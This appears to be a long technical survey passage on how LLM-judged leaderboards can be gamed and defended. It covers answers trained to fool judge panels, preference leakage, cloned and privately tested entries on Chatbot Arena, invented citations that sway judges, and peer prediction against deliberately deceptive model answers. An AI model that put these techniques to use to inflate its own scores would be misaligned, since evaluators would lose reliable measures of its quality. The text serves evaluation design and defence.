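Most of the 55% comes from how lenient the judges were individually. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of wrong answers. Zhou attributes the panel's failure to a shared blind spot, and the judges did tend to accept the same errors. The stronger evidence for a shared weakness is that training against Qwen alone made the other two judges accept more errors. Averaged over all three training runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers. After training against the whole panel, it accepted 73%.

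The judges failed although they could have solved the questions. Qwen3-4B got 93% right when it worked alone. Similarly, GPT-4 solved the bookshop question once the two wrong answers were removed from its prompt. When Qwen3-4B was told to recalculate before judging, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the participant's answer still visible, it accepted 1.2%. Writing the answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the answers. On the programming problems, the smallest judge did worse with the same instruction.

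### Preference leakage

A participant that never consults the judge may still benefit from it if its training data came from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean a judge's bias towards models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate "student" models on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the three original models as judges.

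If x is the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, and y the win rate the same student gets from its rival's teacher, their measure simplifies to

leakage = (x − y) / [(x + y)(2 − x − y)]

Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 64% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 36%. Leakage is then 0.28/(1 × 1) = 28%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a student does not raise this figure just by being better.

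| Teachers, also the judges | Leakage, Mistral-7B students | Leakage, Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the bias as widespread, but every large bias they report involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's student about as much as its own.

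The effect was stronger when the teacher and judge were more closely related. In the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when a closely related model from the same company did the judging, and to 2.8% when an older one did. Leakage was also lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from the teachers' preferences between answers instead of from answers the teachers had written. But *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge transmitted behavioural traits to a neutral student through its preferences alone.

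The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small classifier matched answers to the right student 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting them to remove the style cut leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but reduced it less between Llama and Gemini. This is some evidence that a judge can favour a familiar style without recognising the author.

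The effect on a real leaderboard is less certain. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as students of GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval than on the human-voted Arena. Three models are too few to separate leakage from ordinary differences between the two leaderboards.

### How a tester detects circularity

The clearest test enters the same participant twice, once with ordinary answers and once with answers chosen or trained using the judge. On questions with known answers, let p₀ and p₁ be the judge's pass rates for the two entries, and a₀ and a₁ their accuracies. Then

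false gain = (p₁ − p₀) − (a₁ − a₀)

In Zhou's training experiment, the pass rate rose by 0.22 while accuracy fell by 0.01, a gap of 0.23, so the whole rise in the pass rate was false. For the strict judge in the four-draft example, the pass rate rose by 0.42 and accuracy by 0.34, a gap of 0.08, so most of the rise was real. If the questions have no answer key, human verdicts on both entries can replace accuracy.

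An organiser who can't get two versions of an entry can mix questions whose correct answers are secret into the ranking and compare how often the judge accepts each participant's wrong answers. Comparing the gap between pass rate and accuracy works poorly, because that gap is naturally larger for weaker participants. With 100 wrong answers from each of two participants, their acceptance rates must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A high acceptance rate is a reason to ask how a participant built its entry, but the participant may just write persuasively without any help from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends always letting a mechanical check overrule a judge's approval.

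To test whether judges favour related models, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) plants a statement that contradicts the source text in an answer and asks the judge to find it. It then compares how often each judge misses contradictions in answers from its own model and from other models. Because the right verdict is known, a miss can't be put down to the judge's taste.

Organisers can also check a ranking by changing the judge. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) uses a judge from a different model family to guard against circularity, and calculates agreement separately for a subset of important systems so that easy comparisons don't inflate it. The organiser should investigate any participant that falls many places under the new judge. Keeping its place doesn't prove a participant's answers are sound, since judges that had taken no part in the training also missed Zhou's errors.

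An organiser can also repeat Clarke and Dietz's simulation before a contest, by letting the judge reorder or select from last year's entries and checking the new ranking against human verdicts. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that such checks need fresh human judgments in every round, because agreement measured on older systems may not hold once participants adopt the judge's methods. She also argues that safeguards such as panels and varied prompts would become useless if participants built them into their own systems, which they can do. Secret correct answers are less vulnerable to this, because a participant that learns to match them has learned to answer the questions.

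Human verdicts are most useful near the top of the ranking and on any participant under suspicion. Suppose the judge picks a participant's answers over a close rival's 60% of the time, and people pick them 45% of the time. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance over 200 questions, but it could easily be chance over 27.

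## Entering the same model several times

A participant can also rise by entering one model under several names. These clones can change the ranking even if every verdict is fair. Each clone gets its own slightly random score, and people mostly notice the best one. Clones also add opponents, and a model's score depends on which opponents it has faced.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose two identical entries are scored, each with a standard error of 10 points. On average, the higher score is 10/√π, or about 5.6 points, above their true score. Each further entry raises the average best score, but by less than the one before.

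| Identical entries | Expected excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors, and they scale with the standard error. Four times as many verdicts would halve them.

Arena's points are Bradley–Terry strengths multiplied by about 174. The gap of 0.32 between its first and twentieth models in early 2026 is about 56 points, or 3 points per place. A gain of 5.6 points would therefore move a model up about two places. Entering copies also improves a participant's chance of finishing first. If ten participants each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance, but a participant that enters five copies has 5 of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

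In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B twice on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, without telling the operator that the entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical entries would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so a gap this large is not unusual.

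### Which models gain most

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* uses simulation to estimate how many places a model gains in the ranking by being entered several times. The researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, which are based on human votes, as the models' true strengths. They generated artificial votes from these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each pair of models the leaderboard's average number of votes. For each model in turn, they added one to five clones and recorded the best rank among the copies.

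With a single clone, some models gained around eight places on average on the Expert, Multiturn and Coding boards, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the Text board, where each pair has more votes. The models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores, so a few extra points took them past several.

The very best and worst models gained almost nothing, probably because scores are more spread out at both ends of the ranking. The best models also have little room to rise, since one that never finishes below third can gain at most two places.

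The simulated voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, whereas real votes fit it less well. The simulation therefore favours the existing ranking method, because clones can benefit from little except chance.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Every clone in those simulations appears on the leaderboard, whereas private testing lets a company see several scores and publish only one. Singh and colleagues used battles collected between January and March 2025 to identify 27 anonymous models on Chatbot Arena as Meta's, tested shortly before the company released Llama 4. They identified ten as Google's. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

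Variants usually differ, so the highest scorer may be a better model as well as a luckier one. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so some of it is probably real. Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, had been customised for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made this clearer.

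In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator, then called LMArena, did not deny that companies tested many variants. It replied that any company could do so if the site had capacity, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. LMArena also noted that the margins of error for the two identical Aya entries overlapped. The overlap shows that the copies may be equally good, but readers can still see one ranked above the other.

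The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the scores were drawn from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen, and that this width determined the result. It adds that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. LMArena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

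The 11 points are the better estimate of the gain from luck. By the arithmetic above, they imply a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. LMArena calls the effect minimal, but at 3 points per place, 11 points would move a model up three or four places near the top of the 2026 board. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 10 points. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta actually gained, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores.

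LMArena also argued that fresh votes after release remove the advantage. If the old votes still count, the advantage shrinks gradually. An entry that starts 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 5 points too high after 3,000 more. Discarding the votes from private testing would remove the error at once.

In September 2025, LMArena began tagging models as "preliminary" if they had been tested anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the tag and still allows companies to test several variants privately. It doesn't specify a maximum number of variants or how many fresh votes are enough. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

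### Making producers choose in advance

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proposes a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank (YRWR), which removes most of the incentive to enter clones without having to detect them. Each producer first ranks its own models. The program then calculates Bradley–Terry scores as usual and corrects them:

corrected score = the lowest score among the model itself and all models its producer ranked above it

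For example, the two Aya entries scored 1069 and 1052 points. If Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, both copies would have kept their scores. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have received 1052. Cohere could not have known which copy would be luckier, so its best corrected score would have been 1069 or 1052 with equal probability. The average is 1060.5, the same as for one entry, whereas the present method always gives Cohere 1069.

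In the simulations, even five clones brought almost no gain under YRWR, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The rankings were also closer to the true order because the producers' own rankings added information. This advantage disappeared only when the producers' rankings contained very large errors.

But producers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the board for open models. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open one too. Applying the correction separately within each board solves this, but the same two models may then appear in a different order on different boards.

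A more serious weakness is that a producer can submit clones one after another. After seeing one clone's score, the producer can enter another and rank it above all the earlier ones, so their low scores no longer count against it. The producer can repeat this until a clone scores well by chance. YRWR therefore needs a rule against adding models freely or changing their order after scores are known.

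### Changing the opponents

Clones can also change a ranking when there is no noise. Suppose A beats B in 40% of comparisons and C in 65%, while B and C are evenly matched. When every pair has the same number of verdicts, Bradley–Terry scores rank participants by overall win rate, so B ranks above A. Entering a second copy of C puts A above B.

| Participant | Win rate with one C | Win rate with two copies of C |
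|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| B | 55.0% | 53.3% |

A overtakes B because only a third of A's comparisons are now against B, down from half. This could not happen if the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the stronger of two models would then do better against every opponent.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested the effect of duplicate entries on more than 100,000 human votes covering 55 Arena models. For each model they wanted to raise, they searched for the other model whose duplication would help it most and added ten copies of that model. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were easier to raise.

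These gains are probably overstated, because each copy received the same votes as the original. Pairs have about 67 votes on average, so a win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If A had been lucky against C, ten copies of C repeated that luck ten times, whereas real copies would have collected their own votes. The researchers also chose the most helpful model to copy after seeing the results. A participant would need access to the model it wanted to copy, which is easy if the weights are public.

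As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. Their preferred setting cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A stronger setting raised the average to 4.39.

### Ratings that ignore exact copies

A rating method is *clone-invariant* if adding copies leaves the ratings of everything else unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes this as a way to include all available data without first removing duplicates. Some voting rules offer a narrower guarantee. Under Ranked Pairs, for example, clones can't change which candidate wins a classical election. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight clones to eight simulated agents and found that errors in ranking the original eight generally increased, particularly in the top three places.

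*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from the studies of novelty) derives ratings from a game with three players. One player picks a question, the "king" picks a model, and the "rebel" picks a model to challenge it. The king wants its model's answer to win, the rebel wants it to lose, and the first player wants a question that separates the two models. At equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A model's rating is how much the king would then gain or lose by switching to it.

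A duplicate question gives the first player no new option, so the copies can share the original's weight. But a game can have many equilibria, and a common way to select one starts by giving every option equal weight, which favours options with many copies. The researchers' method treats identical options as one.

The experiment used 500 questions and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and added copies of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well below first place under ordinary Elo ratings, which are closely related to Bradley–Terry scores, but it stayed first under the game-based ratings even with 500 copies. A participant could exploit this weakness of Elo on any site that accepts questions from the public by repeatedly submitting questions that its rivals answer badly.

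The researchers also tried up to 1,000 near-duplicates, which they made by taking exact copies and shifting their results by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but the game-based ranking changed gradually, while the Elo ranking became more and more distorted. This was a mild test, because rewording a real question could change the verdicts much more.

None of these tests added a duplicate model, and the game may be less robust to duplicates. The rebel is penalised for choosing the same model as the king, but could avoid the penalty by choosing a clone under another name, which would tie with the king's model. The clone is then no longer redundant, because it gives the rebel a new option.

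### Clones in front of a model judge

Only the game-based experiment used a model judge. The Aya experiment and *Leaderboard Hacking* used human votes, and the simulations in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* started from scores based on human votes. The same arithmetic applies to model judges because a ranking program receives only wins, losses and ties, whether a person or a model decided them.

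The amount of luck may be different, however. On Arena, two clones face different questions and voters. A model judge usually gives all participants the same questions, so an unusually favourable set helps both clones equally. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in their scores, the better of two clones gains

standard error × √((1 − ρ)/π)

With a standard error of 10 points, the gain is 5.6 points when ρ is 0 but 2.8 when ρ is 0.75. When clones submit identical answers, their scores differ only because of noise in the judging, while clones that generate new answers also benefit from chance variation in the quality of their answers.

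An organiser can measure this luck by having one participant answer all the questions several times and entering each set of answers in a separate run. The standard deviation of the resulting scores replaces the 10 points in the first table. The true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one with five sets of answers, and 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty.

The organiser tests the effect on opponents by entering all the sets together and comparing the order of the other participants with and without them. It is important to repeat the test with copies of different participants, because copies of one model may reverse the order of two closely ranked opponents while copies of another change nothing.

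## Choosing a ranking procedure that resists manipulation

A manipulation that fools the judge changes the ranking only if it helps one participant more than a rival, and by more than the gap between them. Suppose the judge's errors add bi to participant i's true strength θi on the Bradley–Terry scale. Then i finishes above a better participant j if

bi − bj > θj − θi

A trick that turns one in ten losses into wins raises an evenly matched participant's win rate from 50% to 55%, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. That would move it past about a dozen rivals on a board with gaps as small as Arena's in early 2026, but past none on a board where neighbours were 0.5 apart. Asking more questions does not change b.

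Random errors do less harm, especially between participants of similar strength. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that if two participants differ in strength by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts also differ by Δ. The effect of a flipped verdict on the scores therefore grows with Δ, from negligible for close pairs to large for distant ones. In their simulation, every judge agreed with people on 60% of comparisons, but the rankings got much worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs.

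Six small judges also ranked 200 school texts and 200 student essays. When the order of each pair was swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter. These last two correlations rest on 12 data points, and people wrote all the texts.

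This is more reassuring about noise than about cheating, because manipulation shifts results in one direction and most pairs at the top of a leaderboard are closely matched.

### Do pairwise rankings follow correct answers?

*Correct Looks Better* provides the best evidence that a ranking can survive many poor verdicts. Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. They then showed a judge two answers and asked which it was more confident was correct, without allowing ties. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting Bradley–Terry rankings and the rankings by accuracy.

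| Benchmark (models ranked) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects (12) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (10) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (27) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning (13) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

With gpt-oss-20b as judge, Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings, was above 0.9 on these four benchmarks. The fifth, SimpleQA, was harder for the judges.

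The researchers made the task somewhat easier by dropping models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Restoring the close models on GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41, lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict. Even rankings made from these comparisons alone had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for rankings made from all comparisons. Correcting the scores for length, headings, bold type and lists changed the rankings little, as did correcting for answers from the judge's own model family.

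### When the judge knows less than the participants

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and four of the five judges could answer fewer than 10% of them. Remeli and Hardt compared the pairwise rankings with rankings from a *direct judge*, which marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted without seeing the answer key.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Tau, pairwise | Tau, direct |
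|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

With gpt-oss-20b, the pairwise ranking put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% for the direct ranking. Pairwise judging did better with three of the four weak judges, and the researchers conclude that it is safer when the judge's quality is unknown. But Phi-4's pairwise ranking was still useless, because its tau of 0.16 is close to no correlation.

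The comparison may also favour pairwise judging. The researchers left out pairs in which a model had declined to answer, but the direct judge had to grade those replies. Phi-4 marked 77% of them incorrect, which lowered the Claude models' rankings because they declined most often. Gemma's direct ranking did well even though it passed 91% of the attempted answers, because the few it failed came mostly from the least accurate models.

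### Repeated text

Some models kept writing after their final answer, repeating a sentence or inventing further questions and answering them. Remeli and Hardt call this *echo* and tested whether it affected o3's verdicts on 500 pairs of BIG-Bench Hard answers that were both right or both wrong. They appended three more copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. Answer A's chance of winning fell from 0.65 to 0.29 when the copies were added to A, and rose to 0.81 when they were added to B.

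When only one of the answers was correct, there was no clear effect. Adding the echo to A instead of B lowered A's chance of winning by 52 percentage points on the first set of pairs, but by only 7 on these 108 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 6, so there were too few pairs to rule out a moderate effect.

Echo, the repeated text in some answers, helped the ranking because it was a sign of a weak model. It appeared in 98% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, and in none from GPT-4o. But a participant could delete the repeated text with a short program and raise its win rate without answering any more questions correctly. If all its answers had echoed and its rivals' had not, a rough upper estimate of the gain is about 36 points on 58% of comparisons, or 21 points overall. A clue that works among honest participants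 can therefore fail once someone has a reason to remove it.

Remeli and Hardt show that ordinary judge errors often leave the order of well-separated models intact, but their results apply only to questions with correct answers. They did not test participants who optimise their answers to win comparisons, and they list this as future work.

### Correcting the scores

Defences differ in which kinds of manipulation they stop and how much they cost to run. Costs below are relative to having one judge read each pair in both orders.

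| Defence | What it can stop | What can still get through | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores corrected for style | Gains from length or formatting | Anything the correction does not measure | No calls, but some trusted answers |
| Median of three judges | A trick that works on one judge | A weakness the judges share | Three times the calls |
| A warning in the prompt | The bias it names | Other biases | Almost none |
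| A second look by the judge | Some biases, named or not | Errors the judge can't see | At least one more call per verdict |
| Removing presentation before judging | Decorative citations | Mistakes made in the removal | Five to six times the price |
| Peer prediction | One participant lying alone | Copies, clones and collusion | More computing, growing with the square of the number of participants |

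A corrected Bradley–Terry model adds a term for the suspected bias. If xi measures a feature of participant i and c is the judge's preference for it, then i's chance of beating j depends on

θi − θj + c(xi − xj)

It may be impossible to estimate c from the verdicts. Suppose x is 1 for models from the judge's own company and 0 for the rest, and the company's models come out 0.5 stronger than expected. They may be better by 0.5, or the judge may favour them by 0.5, and the win rates would be the same in either case.

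In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this for any feature that never varies within an item. Adding δxi to every strength and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predictions unchanged. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. The program still prints a corrected score because it uses an added assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature.

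The main test met that assumption by design, because its 30 answers varied separately in correctness and elaboration. With the correction, rankings from five cheap judges found a larger share of the five best answers, with gains of 0.20 to 0.32 (from 0.50 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B). The correction made no difference for the strongest judges. When quality was correlated with the feature, the correction also removed real differences in quality, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

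An organiser can test the assumption on ten or more answers of known quality, and use the correction only if it makes their ranking more accurate. Alternatively, the organiser can measure c by showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that only the length differs.

This result probably weakens one of Remeli and Hardt's findings. An answer's length varies from question to question, so the verdicts contain information about a preference for length. But a model's family never varies, and each of their rankings used one judge, so the small change after correcting for self-preference is little evidence of how much self-preference there was. Using judges from several companies would help, because each model would then share a family with one judge but not the others.

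Participants can also exploit a correction, as when AlpacaEval's length adjustment raised the null entry's win rate.

### Using several judges

A majority vote can give limited protection when two participants are closely matched. Suppose they are equally good, and a trick makes one of three judges always vote for the first. The first participant then wins unless both other judges vote against it. If those two judges agree with each other 80% of the time, its win rate is 60%. If they agree only half the time, its win rate is 75%, so the majority vote distorts the result more than averaging the three judges' votes, which would give 67%.

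A safer method is to calculate a separate Bradley–Terry score from each judge and take the median. If one judge is fooled, it can raise a participant no higher than the higher of its scores from the other two judges. The median fails too if the trick works on two judges, and Zhou's experiment showed that answers trained against one judge can fool others.

Han and Kim tested whether agreement between judges makes a conclusion more reliable. Arena voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the voters on 7. Requiring Luna and one of the other judges to agree gave 8 conclusions, 7 of which matched the voters, but left the other 15 pairs undecided. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not improve accuracy,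 because both made the same single mistake.

A second judge can expose a bad one, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. The majority verdict of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, below the 0.89 of the best two on their own. Collecting more verdicts did not correct a poor judge either. The best two needed only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs, while Luna failed to settle on the human favourite in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim suggest that a small set of human labels would show which judge to use.

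*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes estimating each judge's reliability together with the participants' strengths, without an answer key. It reports the clearest gains when informative and noisy judges are mixed. The method might be vulnerable to manipulation, because if the same trick fools most judges, a judge that isn't fooled could look unreliable.

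### Warning the judge about its biases

Soumik compared nine ways of prompting or combining judges, including a plain prompt. The table shows four of them. It gives their agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and their accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive. In "Combined", the judge uses scoring criteria, reasons step by step and sees the answers in both orders.

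| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |

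No method was best everywhere. Part of Flash's gain on MT-Bench may come from calling more ties. Ties rose from 4% to 16% of its verdicts, and 24% of the human labels were ties. Step-by-step reasoning helped or did no harm on LLMBar, and it reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. But it moved GPT-4o from neutral to favouring padded answers.

Soumik advises against judging in both orders on data like LLMBar, because contradictory verdicts become ties, which the study counts as errors. This advice does not apply to a ranking that counts a tie as half a win. In that case, judging in both orders gives the same total as averaging the two orders, so it removes position bias without discarding correct verdicts.

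*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests deceptive presentation more directly. In one of its seven tests, the wrong answer cited invented studies and the correct one cited nothing. The judge was either warned beforehand about bias towards answers with citations or reviewed its verdict for that bias afterwards.

| Judge | No help | Warning | Reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
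| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

A warning worked better than reviewing the verdict when an answer contained an invented citation. Claude's reviews often identified the citation as invented but still called the verdict unbiased. Across seven tests and three judges, reviewing helped in 20 of 21 cases. Against long answers, it worked much better than a warning, raising Gemma's accuracy from 76% to 92%.

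In the citation test, a judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100%. The results therefore don't show whether a warned judge would also mark down honest participants for real citations. The organiser also has to know which trick to warn the judge about. When Claude reviewed its verdicts for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on invented citations rose only to 80.8%.

### What a tie can cost

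A stricter warning may tell the judge to call a tie unless the answers differ in substance. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026; a different Zhao from the study of contentless answers) tested whether this makes judges miss real differences in quality. They wrote 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, one answer gave all the supporting steps, while the other omitted a step and displayed citations. Two people working independently both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

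| Judge | No warning | Ignore citations and polish | Correctness first | Tie if both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The last column mostly shows judges following instructions, since that prompt told them to ignore missing support. The third prompt's results are more informative, because Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma still called many ties even though they were allowed to use support as a tiebreaker.

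The warnings did have a purpose, because without one GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86% of pairs whose content was otherwise the same. In a small ranking of four systems, it gave 98% of the available points to a full answer with citations and 67% to the same answer without them.

To avoid both problems, Zhao and colleagues use two calls. The first rewrites both answers as lists of claims, reasoning and missing support, with the source names removed, and the second compares the lists. The two full answers then received 83% each, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time in the 100-pair test. The first call may do some of the judging itself, because it records what is missing.

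Random ties do not change the expected order, but they make it harder to detect. If a judge turns a share t of its verdicts into ties, a win rate w becomes

t/2 + (1 − t)w

With t = 0.8, a 60% win rate shrinks to 52%, and the organiser needs about five times as many questions, a factor of 1/(1 − t), to rank closely matched participants. If ties occur mainly in comparisons where one participant is better, the organiser may not be able to recover the order however many questions they add.

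### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* does not ask a model which answer is better. It scores an answer by how much it helps a model predict what the other participants wrote. The idea comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, using a model they call the *expert*, which can be very small. For one question, the scoring works as follows:

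1. The expert calculates how probable participant T's answer is, given only the question.
2. The expert reads participant S's answer and calculates the probability of T's answer again.
3. S receives the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up each participant's scores.

As a formula, the score of participant s is

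Ss = Σ [log P(At | As) − log P(At)]

where the sum runs over the targets t and the experts. If the expert gives T's answer a probability of 0.10 at first and 0.40 after reading S's answer, S earns log 4, or 1.39. If S's answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.05, S loses 0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so the probabilities are tiny, but the subtraction works in the same way.

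A weak expert can be an advantage because it can't solve the question itself. Its predictions depend heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes them worse than it would a strong expert's. Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and tested whether the scores distinguished the two groups. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

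The results vary between models, however. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the figure was 79% for an expert with 360 million parameters but only 44% for the much larger Qwen2.5-3B.

The researchers also measured how well each method's scores predicted whether an answer was correct, using participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The results are correlations, which tend to be low when one of the two variables has only two values, here correct or incorrect.

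| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction does better than ordinary judging only with the three smallest models, and the best result in the table comes from the largest ordinary judge. An organiser with a capable judge therefore has little reason to switch. The method is more worth considering when every available judge is much weaker than the participants. How well it works also depends on the subject. Averaged by topic, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

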